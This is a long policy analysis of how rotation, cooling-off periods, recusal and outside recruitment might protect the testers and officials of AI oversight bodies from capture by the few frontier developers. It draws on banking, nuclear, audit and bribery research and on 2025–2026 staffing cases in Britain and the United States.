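American bank regulators mostly rotate the person in charge of a large bank's supervision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2019), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest national banks, moves its lead examiners to a different bank every five years. The Comptroller's office also has other staff review the examiners' findings before the bank receives the final conclusions.

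The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the exception. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the FDIC bars the examiner in charge of a small bank from examining it more than twice in a row, but it lets the case managers who oversee large banks stay for years. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended rotating them too, but the FDIC disagreed.

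GAO's report followed the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which has a rotation policy, supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC supervised Signature. Both regulators had known of numerous problems since as early as 2018, but neither took any enforcement action. Two banks are too few for a real comparison, but rotation was evidently not enough to make the Federal Reserve act.

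Accounting has tried rotating the partner who leads a company's audit and rotating the whole audit firm. Only the second removes the entire team that knows the company. American rules make the lead partner on a listed company's audit hand over after five years and stay away for another five, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Under a 2014 EU regulation, the partner must leave after at most seven years, and the company must normally change firms after ten. Member states can extend the ten-year limit to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender.

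The classic account of rotation is Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of five districts of the US Forest Service. Rangers managed public forests in remote places and dealt constantly with local people who wanted timber or grazing land. The Service moved rangers often, so their lasting friendships and reputations tended to be inside the Service rather than in the places where they worked. Kaufman found that rangers largely did what headquarters wanted. He attributed this partly to the transfers, and also to shared training, inspections and the daily diaries that rangers had to keep. He had no comparison group of rangers who stayed in one place, so his study can't show how much the transfers contributed on their own. But it suggests that rotation can strengthen officials' identification with their agency as well as weaken their ties to the people it regulates.

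### Bribing a stranger

The German government decided in 1998 to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999, journal version 2004) tested the idea in an experiment with students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer its official up to 9 talers of play money, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. Accepting carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid each player 36 talers, and one that favored the firm. The second option paid the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session, 48 in total.

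Some firms dealt with the same official for all 30 rounds, while others met a randomly chosen official each time. Rotation cut the average offer by 44 percent, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. It also cut the share of rounds in which the official chose the harmful option from 43.3 percent to 14.3 percent.

Later experiments found broadly similar results. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe from a stranger.

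These effects are large, but the experiments are better evidence about bribery than about friendship. Abbink's players were anonymous, so no firm and official could become friends. Rotation worked by removing the firm's chance to reward the same official again, which makes it a good remedy for an inspector who hopes for something in return. The anonymity also makes rotation look more effective than it is. Abbink drew each firm's official from a group of only three, so the same pair met about once every three rounds without knowing it. If a real inspector returned to a company after two postings elsewhere, she and the people there would recognise each other.

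### The second visit

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. This may be partly because the factories had improved, in which case a new auditor would also have reported fewer violations. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so an agency that replaces a veteran inspector with a novice may lose the benefit of rotation.

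Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied US inspections of medical device factories. The risk of a later product recall was higher when the same investigator kept returning to a factory. Friendship could explain this, but an investigator who has approved a production line twice may also look at it less closely the third time. Rotation would help in either case.

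Studies of auditors have mixed results, which seem to depend on how much knowledge leaves with the person who moves. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies whose audit partner had to change. Auditors corrected the companies' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner brought a fresh view, and the departing partner presumably took more care because someone would soon check the work. Results from Italy, which has long required companies to change the whole audit firm, are less encouraging. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that accounts were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later years.

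In the United States, state and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the agency changes and not just the examiner. This lets researchers compare how two agencies treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The gap seemed to arise because state regulators gave weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The paper found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. Because the study compares agencies, it can't show whether an individual examiner becomes more lenient over time.

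A time limit does nothing about ties that exist before the first inspection. Chu and colleagues found that Chinese chief auditors were about as lenient towards their home cities early in their time in office as later, so a rule that moved them after three years would still have allowed three years of lenient audits. The better rule is never to assign them to their home cities. The SEC accountants who went easy on their old firms became less lenient the longer they stayed at the agency, so replacing them with new recruits from the same firms would have made things worse.

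### What a newcomer doesn't know

The earlier example of ten findings can also show a drawback of rotation. The inspector opened a finding when its severity exceeded her effort plus her relationship cost, so she opened eight when she had no ties to the company and five when her relationship cost was 3.

Suppose the agency replaces her with a stranger. The relationship cost falls from 3 to 0, but effort rises from 2 to 4 because the stranger doesn't know the company's systems or which explanations to distrust. The stranger opens cases on the six findings with severity above 4, so rotation recovers one of the three lost cases.

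In this model, rotation helps only if it adds less to an inspector's effort than it takes away from their reluctance to open cases against people they know. If effort had risen to 5, the stranger would have opened the same five cases as the friend. The calculation also assumes that the stranger notices all ten findings. A stranger who noticed only 80 percent would open 4.8 cases on average, slightly fewer than the friend's five.

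But newcomers learn, and the congressional auditors who criticised the NRC's rule in 1983 found that a resident inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. The next table assumes that effort falls back to 2 by the third year and that friendships begin to matter in the fourth.

| Year at the company | Effort | Relationship cost | Cases opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
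| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 and after | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An agency that moves its inspectors every three or four years would open an average of seven cases a year. The average would fall to 6.8 with a five-year limit, 6.3 with a seven-year limit and 5.9 with a ten-year limit. By this measure, the NRC's limit was about right in 1980 and has since become too long.

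The answer depends on how close inspectors become to the people they inspect. If they never become more than acquaintances, the relationship cost might stop at 1, in line with the much smaller effect of acquaintance in the experiments by Waytz and colleagues. Inspectors would then open seven cases a year from the fourth year on, and a ten-year limit would work just as well as a three-year one.

Ties could also form almost at once. One person described capture within three weeks to the New York Fed's reviewer. In the extreme case, a newcomer would have the full relationship cost of 3 as well as an effort of 4, and would open only three cases. Rotation would then do harm, because the agency would keep paying for new inspectors to learn the job without gaining any independence. The best interval therefore depends on how quickly inspectors make real friends at a company, which nobody seems to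 have measured.

### Moving between a handful of AI developers

AI oversight bodies do not seem to have published rotation rules for their testers. The closest precedent is GAO's recommendation to the FDIC, which would be harder to apply to AI because testers would have so few companies to rotate between.

If an agency overseeing five frontier developers copied the FDIC's rule for small banks, nobody would lead more than two examinations of a company in a row. If each developer released a model every four months, a lead tester would move on after eight months and return to the first company after 32 months away, well short of the four years that the NRC normally requires. Three-year postings would keep her away for twelve years, but they would also give her time to make friends at each company.

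Rotation assumes that an inspector leaves her relationships behind when she moves to another company. That is a reasonable assumption about a nuclear plant in the countryside, but a poor one about a few AI developers that recruit from each other. If two engineers she knew at the first developer had since joined the second, she would have ties there on her first day. A more useful approach would be to ask officials to disclose whom they know, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, and to assign them accordingly.

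An institute may also have no company assignments to rotate if it organises its testers by hazard, because the same few specialists in hacking or biology will examine every developer's models. Dealing with all the companies probably makes them less attached to any one of them, but moving them to other work would mean giving up the expertise the institute hired them for.

Rotation may lose less knowledge in AI than at a nuclear plant, though. Developers replace their models so often that much of what a tester knew about last year's is out of date. Testers can also pass on their code, whereas a nuclear inspector can't pass on a feel for a noisy pump. A newcomer would still lack knowledge of the company itself, such as who really decides on a release.

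Mixed teams can keep some of that knowledge. If the inspector with ties works alongside a stranger and either can open a case alone, the pair opens at least the six cases the stranger would open. If the inspector with ties also shares what she knows and the stranger's effort drops from 4 to 3, they open seven. If both must agree, they open only the five she would have opened by herself. The stranger therefore needs the authority to open cases without her consent.

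Moving officials between sectors would separate them from the AI industry more thoroughly than rotating them between AI companies. It would suit people who check documents, interview staff or prepare fines, since those skills carry over from banking or aviation. But people who test models could lose too much expertise. If effort rose from 2 to 6, an inspector with no ties would open only four of the ten findings.

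In April 2024, the British and American governments announced a partnership between their AI safety institutes and said they would explore exchanging staff. They wanted to pool scarce expertise, though visiting testers might also help protect independence. A British official in Washington would still know people at the developers, since the field is international, but she would have less reason to worry about her standing with local colleagues after she went home.

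Nuclear safety already uses visitors in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of senior staff from its member states to review how plants operate. To encourage American plants to take part, the NRC makes a one-time cut to some of its own inspections, of 25 or 50 percent depending on the subject. It doesn't normally follow up the visitors' findings, but it inspects the plant itself if they report a significant safety problem or a possible breach of its rules. This division of labour would also suit AI, because the visitors couldn't fine anyone and the home agency would still have to decide whether to act.

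Rotation would also produce evidence that AI oversight currently lacks. If the European AI Office recorded which officials handled each developer and moved them on a fixed schedule, it could compare what different officials found at the same company. A rise in serious findings whenever a new official took over would suggest that the previous one had become too comfortable with the company or had stopped looking closely. With five developers and three-year postings, there would be fewer than two handovers a year, so a pattern would take a long time to emerge.

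## Do cooling-off periods and recusal rules work?

Rotation separates an inspector from a company while she still works for the regulator. Other government rules cover the jobs she holds before and after, and any shares she owns. These rules limit her financial gain and give confidential information time to go out of date. They do much less about friendship, and the British rules expressly allow social contact to continue.

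Exit rules limit officials who leave for industry, often through a cooling-off period, a fixed time when they are barred from connected jobs or from lobbying their old colleagues. Entry rules limit people who arrive from industry, for instance by keeping them off their old employer's cases for a year. Serving officials may also have to recuse themselves (withdraw) from decisions in which they have a personal or financial interest, or divest (sell) the asset that causes the conflict.

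### The rules in Washington, London and Brussels

In the United States, section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on any specific matter, such as an investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their old agency to influence it, and for the most senior the ban lasts two years. Former officials can still join the company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. A separate impartiality regulation normally keeps new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year. Section 208 makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

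Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving government, closed in October 2025. According to *ACOBA's closure* (2025), a government notice, ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, while the Civil Service Commission handles officials. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that the restructuring would not be enough by itself, Civil Service World reported in *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair*.

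Under the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, former ministers normally may not lobby the government for two years, and Cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months before starting a new job. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* set the same two-year lobbying ban for the top grades of the civil service. Officials below those grades need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they made regulatory decisions about the new employer in their last two years, and their own department decides. Most people who test models at AISI are probably in this lower group. These British rules cover people leaving government and set no fixed period for people arriving from industry.

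The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their old institution on matters they were responsible for. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of outside experts who advise the European AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must publish a declaration of their interests.

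| | Leaving for industry | Arriving from industry | While in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters handled; 1 or 2 years without lobbying contact for senior staff | Normally 1 year off specific matters involving the old employer | Crime to act on a matter affecting one's own finances |
| **Britain** | Conditions for up to 2 years; the department decides for most staff | No fixed period | Case-by-case arrangements |
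| **European Union** | 2 years of reporting new jobs; 12 months without lobbying for senior staff | Check for conflicts before appointment | No handling of matters in which a personal interest impairs independence |

These rules hardly mention friends. The American impartiality regulation lists the relationships that should make an official stop and ask for advice. The list includes members of her household, close relatives and recent employers, but not friends. A general clause covers other circumstances that would raise doubts about her impartiality, but it relies on the official to notice the doubt and report it.

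### What each rule does to a friendship

In the earlier example, an inspector found a missing safety test and did not want to name her old colleague, the company's head of safety, in a formal notice. Suppose the two had worked together at the regulator, and he left for the company last month. An exit rule would stop him from phoning her to plead for more time. She would still know that his name would go on the notice, and the rule would not restrict her, even though she makes the decision.

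An American-style entry rule would keep an official who came from a company off its cases for a year, but there is no particular reason to think her friendships there would end by then. SEC accountants became less lenient towards their old firms as they spent more years at the agency, so a longer period would probably work better, though nobody has shown how long it needs to be.

Recusal is the closest fit, because a colleague would then decide what to do about the missing test. He probably has no friend at the company, but he sits near the inspector and may know that the head of safety is her friend. He may also rely on her account of what she found. Ties within a checking team can weaken a check, as they seemed to among the Chinese auditors from the same town. Still, his tie to the company is through her, so he should find the notice easier to write than she does.

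In the example of ten findings, the effect of an exit rule depends on why the inspector is reluctant. She opened only the five findings with severity above 5, because her effort counted as 2 and her reluctance as 3. If 2 points of that reluctance came from hoping for a job at the company and 1 point from friendship, a complete ban on such jobs would lead her to open the seven findings with severity above 3. If all 3 points came from friendship, she would still open only five under the ban.

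### British officials who joined AI companies

The British government publishes summaries of the conditions it sets for departing senior officials. The summaries from DSIT, the science and technology department, cover several people who worked on AI, and DSIT (2026) adds another.

| Former post | New employer | Time before starting | Limits on contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy Director, AI International Policy | Anthropic | 18 days | No engagement for 3 months; for 1 year, no lobbying for policies or contracts that would benefit Anthropic in particular |
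| Director, AI Opportunities and AI Policy | Nscale, an AI infrastructure company | Date not settled | No lobbying for 1 year |
| Head of AI Engineering | Anthropic | 1 day | None listed |
| Head of AI Incubation | Tony Blair Institute, a think tank | 13 days | No lobbying for 1 year |

The department also told these officials not to use privileged information and, for the rest of their time in government, to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve their new employer. It immediately removed the two policy officials who were moving to companies from live policy discussions. These are sensible precautions against leaking secrets or favouring a future employer.

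The standard wording still permits former officials to contact the department as part of "building and maintaining any day-to-day relationships with government". The deputy director who joined Anthropic could also work on all aspects of a cooperation agreement that the government and the company had just signed. The government has reason to allow this contact because it wants these companies as partners, and nothing in the records suggests that any of these people did anything wrong. But the conditions would not reassure someone who worries that regulators will go easy on their friends, because former officials can stay in touch with their friends in the department.

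Judging by their titles, none of the four appears to have tested developers' models. A tester's departure might not appear in the records, because departments have to publish only the decisions about senior civil servants. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many AISI testers have left for the companies they tested, or what conditions applied to them.

The conditions for Rishi Sunak were much tighter. As prime minister he had announced the launch of the institute that became AISI, and in 2025 he took a part-time job advising Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and banned him from lobbying for two years after he left office. It also barred him from initiating any contact with the government for Anthropic, because the committee thought this would make it "impossible to mitigate the risk of perceived lobbying".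 Sunak said he would give the pay to charity and have no contact with the government in the role.

ACOBA was reassured that 14 months had passed since Sunak left office, because a change of government and rapid changes in AI had made much of what he knew less current. That reasoning applies to information but not to social ties, since anyone who liked and admired him in 2024 could still do so after the two-year period ended in July 2026.

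### The recusal that lasted five days

Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep the ARIA job.

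The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), described in a letter to Parliament's science committee how his department had approved the plan. Officials learned of it on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

Anthropic announced the appointment of Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to ask what assessment the government had made and whether any conflict would ever be too serious for recusal. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported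 that senior MPs had forced him out, and *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) points out that the facts fit both accounts.

No evidence has emerged that Clifford favoured Anthropic. The arrangement failed because MPs would not accept it, and it had been public for only five days, so it can't show whether his recusal would have kept ARIA's decisions impartial.

The terms for his last two months, which ran to 6 November, are more informative. McDonald listed a longer set of safeguards for this period:

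- Clifford had to stay out of any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards.
- ARIA's chief executive had to brief the whole board on the arrangements.

The ban on partnerships goes further than recusal. When a chair recuses himself, the colleagues who stay still know what he would like and may need his support the following week. Under a ban, their view of him can't affect the decision because nobody can approve a deal.

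A regulator could not copy that ban. ARIA can do without an Anthropic partnership for two months, but if a regulator suspended its decisions about Anthropic because its chair had joined the company, Anthropic would face no enforcement during the suspension. Recusal is also harder at an AI regulator. ARIA's chair could step out of some meetings and still do most of his job, because much of ARIA's work has nothing to do with AI. Nearly every decision of an AI regulator affects Anthropic or one of its competitors, so a chair who stepped out of all of them would have little left to do.

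McDonald's reply did not name any conflict that the government would consider too serious for recusal to resolve, but he did ask officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. In a separate letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public policy roles and large technology companies. A simple test would be how much of the agenda a person has to miss. Anyone who has to miss more than a small part should choose one job.

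### Shares that nobody can sell

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, divested holdings when he became the first chair of the body that is now AISI. Selling a stake works better than recusal in one respect, because the official can then take part in every decision without a financial interest in the result. But it does not end friendships with founders, whom early investors often know well.

Officials can easily sell shares in a company that trades on a stock exchange. American rules also let them act in a specific matter if they own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved. Officials required to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax. Shares in a private company don't qualify for the $15,000 exemption, and their owner can usually sell them only with the company's consent or in an organised sale at a time the company chooses.

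Many AI developers pay staff partly in shares, so an engineer who moves to a regulator may arrive with a large stake that she can't sell without the company's permission. If her stake is worth $2 million and an order to withdraw a model would cut the company's value by 5 percent, signing that order would cost her $100,000. Keeping her off that company's cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because an order against a rival could raise the value of her shares. Needing permission to sell also gives the company some power over her, even if she never works on its cases.

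If an engineer joining the agency holds shares in the AI developer she is leaving, the agency could ask her to give them up, grant her a waiver or assign her to work that affects no developer. Few engineers would agree to give up their shares, a waiver would leave the conflict in place, and the restricted assignment would waste her knowledge of the company. Alternatively, the company could buy her shares before she starts, at a price set by an independent valuer. Developers might resist that, and the buyout would itself be a favour to a future regulator unless the company offered the same terms to every departing employee.

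If a developer lists its shares, former staff can sell theirs, usually after waiting some months. A regulator could then set a date by which everyone must have sold.

### Do the restrictions change what officials do?

Some officials apparently give up pay to avoid restrictions on what they can do after leaving government. Below the top political posts, the one-year American ban on contacting a former agency generally applies once an official's basic pay reaches a set level, about $195,000 in 2025. The economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied federal payroll records in *Closing the Revolving Door* and found salaries bunched just below that level.

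The prospect of a job in industry therefore matters to officials, which supports the idea that it could influence them. The rule also misses some of the people it should catch, because officials who most want to move to industry have the strongest reason to stay below the salary threshold. Those who never planned to leave accept the raise and the restriction. An agency may also struggle to fill its senior posts if good people avoid promotion. A rule based on officials' work would be harder to avoid than one based on their salary.

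Most American officials face little restriction. According to Chicago Booth, the Project on Government Oversight counted 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff said they would represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving. More than half came from the enforcement division.

Whether closing the revolving door between regulators and industry does more good than harm depends on the industry. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a company that wants to launch a series of products, each of which earns it a gain *G*. With probability *q*, a product is unsafe and does damage *D* to other people. The damage from an unsafe product exceeds the gain, but the average damage across all products is smaller than the gain (*D > G > qD*), so the government should approve products unless somebody finds evidence of danger.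 It employs an expert to look for that evidence, and the expert can hide it.

A company can't sign a contract to reward an expert for hiding evidence, so it has to build a reputation for doing so. If it hires lenient experts at good pay, later experts see this and expect the same. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that this makes jobs more effective than bribes, which are secret. No one needs to discuss a deal, so whistleblower protection and similar measures against bribery don't help.

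A simplified version shows when the promise is believable. Let *w* be the value of the job to the lenient expert and its cost to the company, and let *δ* be how much the company values the next product compared with this one. Assume the expert always spots an unsafe product. The company keeps its promise if what it would save by breaking it is no more than the future gains it would lose:

*w ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × q × (G − w)*

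If *D* = 10, *G* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, the most an impatient company (*δ* = 0.5) can credibly promise is about 0.67, while a patient one (*δ* = 0.9) can promise about 2.57. The government could deter the expert by paying a bonus of at least that much for evidence of danger, but the bonus must be almost four times as large when the company is patient. Frequent contact has the same effect as patience, since the next product comes sooner. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that the government can leave the revolving door unrestricted if the company and the agency seldom meet or the company is impatient. Restrictions become valuable when a patient company meets the agency often, and frontier developers, which release models every few months, seem closer to that case.

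Their preferred restriction would bar experts from joining the company only if they had reported no evidence of danger. Skilled people could still move to industry, but they could no longer get a job at the company by hiding evidence. If an expert writes several reports, the ban would depend on the early ones. Otherwise, the company could try to win the expert over during the early reports, which wouldn't affect the ban.

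The rule punishes an honest expert who looked hard at a safe product and found nothing. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that if a company can affect how safe its products are, it may invest less in safety so that it can hire more experts. Their basic model also assumes that experts can't invent evidence. A tester can find some flaw in nearly any AI model, so the condition would need to require a serious finding that a colleague had reproduced.

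The model assumes that experts care only about pay, but the conditional ban's advantage over a blanket one also applies when an inspector has friends in industry. A blanket ban restricts the inspector equally whether or not she writes up the missing test. Under a conditional ban, an inspector who might want an industry job later has a reason to record her friend's breach, because keeping quiet would bar her from taking one.

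Officials who arrive from industry may deserve more attention than those who leave for it, though most of the political argument and most of the British rulebook concern those who leave. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a study of Brazilian health purchasing by Barbosa and Straub, which found that officials who later joined private suppliers had bought at lower prices, while officials who came from suppliers bought more from their old employers and paid more. The officials who came from suppliers had already worked for them, so hope of a first job there can't explain the pattern, though some may have hoped to return.

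### Effort and recruitment

Exit rules can also weaken an agency's work. SEC lawyers who later joined law firms were, if anything, tougher than their colleagues, perhaps partly to impress future employers. Officials have less reason to gain experience they can't use afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz add that people may accept lower government pay because they expect a better-paid job later, so barring such moves would raise the wage bill. Kempf, who studied credit rating analysts, told Chicago Booth that a cooling-off period for financial regulators might hurt their job prospects. Thomas Wollmann, who found favouritism among patent examiners, generally supports slowing the revolving door, but agrees that a government that recruits only from its own ranks will have few candidates.

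British watchdogs have run into the same trade-off. The Ethics and Integrity Commission reviewed the exit rules at the prime minister's request and noted that critics call them "toothless" (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). Legal experts told the review that the government could enforce the rules only by backing them with criminal sanctions. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says that ministers would need new legislation to make former colleagues repay money. The Commission recommended exploring sanctions, including against the new employers, and publishing a register of serious breaches, but it worried that a punitive system would deter talented people from joining the civil service. The Civil Service Commission began its own review in April 2026 and started auditing how departments apply the rules to lower grades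 (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). That audit could matter for AISI, where the department decides most cases itself.

Sanctions on employers would suit AI better than they suit most industries. There are only a few frontier developers, all of them want good relations with governments, and a company named on a public register would have to explain the listing when it next sought a government contract. These sanctions would also add no personal risk for an engineer considering a government job.

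### How long should the wait be?

Proposed cooling-off periods range from one year to five. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2015 would, for two years, have banned former financial regulators from lobbying and current ones from taking part in actions that would substantially benefit a former employer. It would also have banned the bonuses that some firms pay staff who leave for government. In 2017 President Trump ordered a five-year ban on appointees lobbying their old agencies. He revoked the order as he left office in January 2021, which released everyone who had promised to obey it, so a ban meant to outlast the government that imposes it needs to be in a statute.

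De Chiara and Schwarz think a single cooling-off period for all agencies is unlikely to be best, and that its length should depend on what the official reported. For AI, it should also depend on the period's purpose. If the aim is to protect secrets, six months to a year may be enough, since developers replace their models often. A longer wait would harm a tester, because her skills go out of date just as fast. British rules already allow departments to pay people during a waiting period or find them other work, and paying for six months would remove much of the hardship.

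A cooling-off period meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer has to be long enough to make them less attractive to hire. Two years is a reasonable starting point for officials who can recommend a fine, but would be excessive for a junior programmer who maintains the testing software. No proposed period is long enough for friendships to fade. It would help more to have officials disclose whom they know at each developer, as nuclear inspectors do, and to keep them off matters their friends are responsible for. When a colleague leaves for a developer, the agency could do the same for whoever worked most closely with that person. The department already tells key staff when a former official is under a lobbying ban, so it has a partial list to start from.

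A recusal rule that covered friendships would soon leave a small institute short of people. If an institute had ten testers, and each had a close friend at three of the five developers, on average only four testers would be free to examine any one developer, and the institute's only specialist in biological weapons might not be among them.

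## Can an AI regulator be staffed from outside the industry?

A small institute would need few recusals if it hired testers with no friends at the developers. It could recruit them from other professions, such as biology, criminal prosecution or aviation inspection. These recruits would also have the standards of their own profession to live up to. A former aviation inspector might see fining a company as an ordinary part of the job, while a former AI engineer might feel she was betraying her old colleagues.

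The second advantage may be unusually large in AI. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes AI as an immature field with much thinner professional norms than law or biomedical research. Recruits from older professions would bring habits that the field hasn't developed yet.

Few outsiders understand frontier models. Developers keep much of what they know secret because they compete with each other, as the think tank IFP points out, so the surest way to learn it is to work for one of them. Many of the other people with relevant skills have probably studied with someone at a developer or applied for a job at one, though nobody seems to have counted. An agency that turned away both groups would have independent staff who might not understand the test results.

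The evidence that hiring from industry makes a whole agency more lenient is also weak. In Australia, the effect disappeared once Grabosky and Braithwaite controlled for the number of staff. The better evidence concerns how officials treat their own former employers, and a rule keeping new staff off those companies' cases can address that.

### The two directors of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, for the American centre, then still called CAISI. The department replaced him with an outsider within days, four by most accounts. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still going through the joining process at the time.

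Officials said little publicly beyond thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to the Financial Express's summary, The Washington Post reported that the White House pulled Burns from the job after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed the move partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that "many believe" this and asked for the specific justification.

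The White House may have been acting on the argument about friendship, fearing that Burns would go easy on his old colleagues, or it may have wanted to keep out someone from a company it was in dispute with over military use of AI. The second explanation fits the facts better. A general worry about leniency towards former employers should have applied to OpenAI too, but Burns had also worked there and none of these accounts mentions that as a problem. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

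Officials could also have had both motives. Those in a quarrel with a company may sincerely expect its former employee to take its side, and a director who had to stay out of every Anthropic matter would have missed much of the work. But researchers at the developers will have noticed that the government can drop them over which company they worked for. A rule against hiring a director from any developer, announced in advance, would at least treat candidates from every developer alike.

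Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, is a good fit for the proposal to hire outsiders. He has a doctorate in neuroscience, spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Fall's independence from the industry made little difference in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. He had reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities, and his office seems to have tested them only days earlier. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story, quotes officials who say the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for the export controls. One official said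 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was presenting himself as Anthropic's friend. Fall held technical meetings with the company about restoring access. That same month, the administration stopped his centre from publishing its assessments.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but in its April statement the department had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted Fall too. Axios describes a resignation, however, and NDTV notes that the administration had not disclosed the reason. Nothing suggests that he left because he was an outsider.

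Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director while also running its parent institute, NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported that the centre still didn't have one in November.

Britain's institute has leaders from both inside and outside the industry. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so the difference in results is poor evidence about who makes a better recruit.

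### What expertise costs

Governments usually cite pay as the reason they don't have more experts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. IFP uses $195,200 as the top of the ordinary scale in Washington. Kupor (2026), in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, describes two ways around that scale. The company figures below apply the Federation's multiples to IFP's number and include shares and bonuses as well as salary.

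| Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Federal post classed as critical, 2026 | up to $253,100 |
| Up to 400 federal posts in national security investment programmes | up to $400,000 |
| New PhD at an AI company | often about $390,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | about $980,000 or more |

The law allows up to 800 of the $400,000 posts, which are for people who can arrange deals in areas such as critical minerals. AI testers don't qualify, but the posts show that the government can match a new PhD's pay when a president wants it to.

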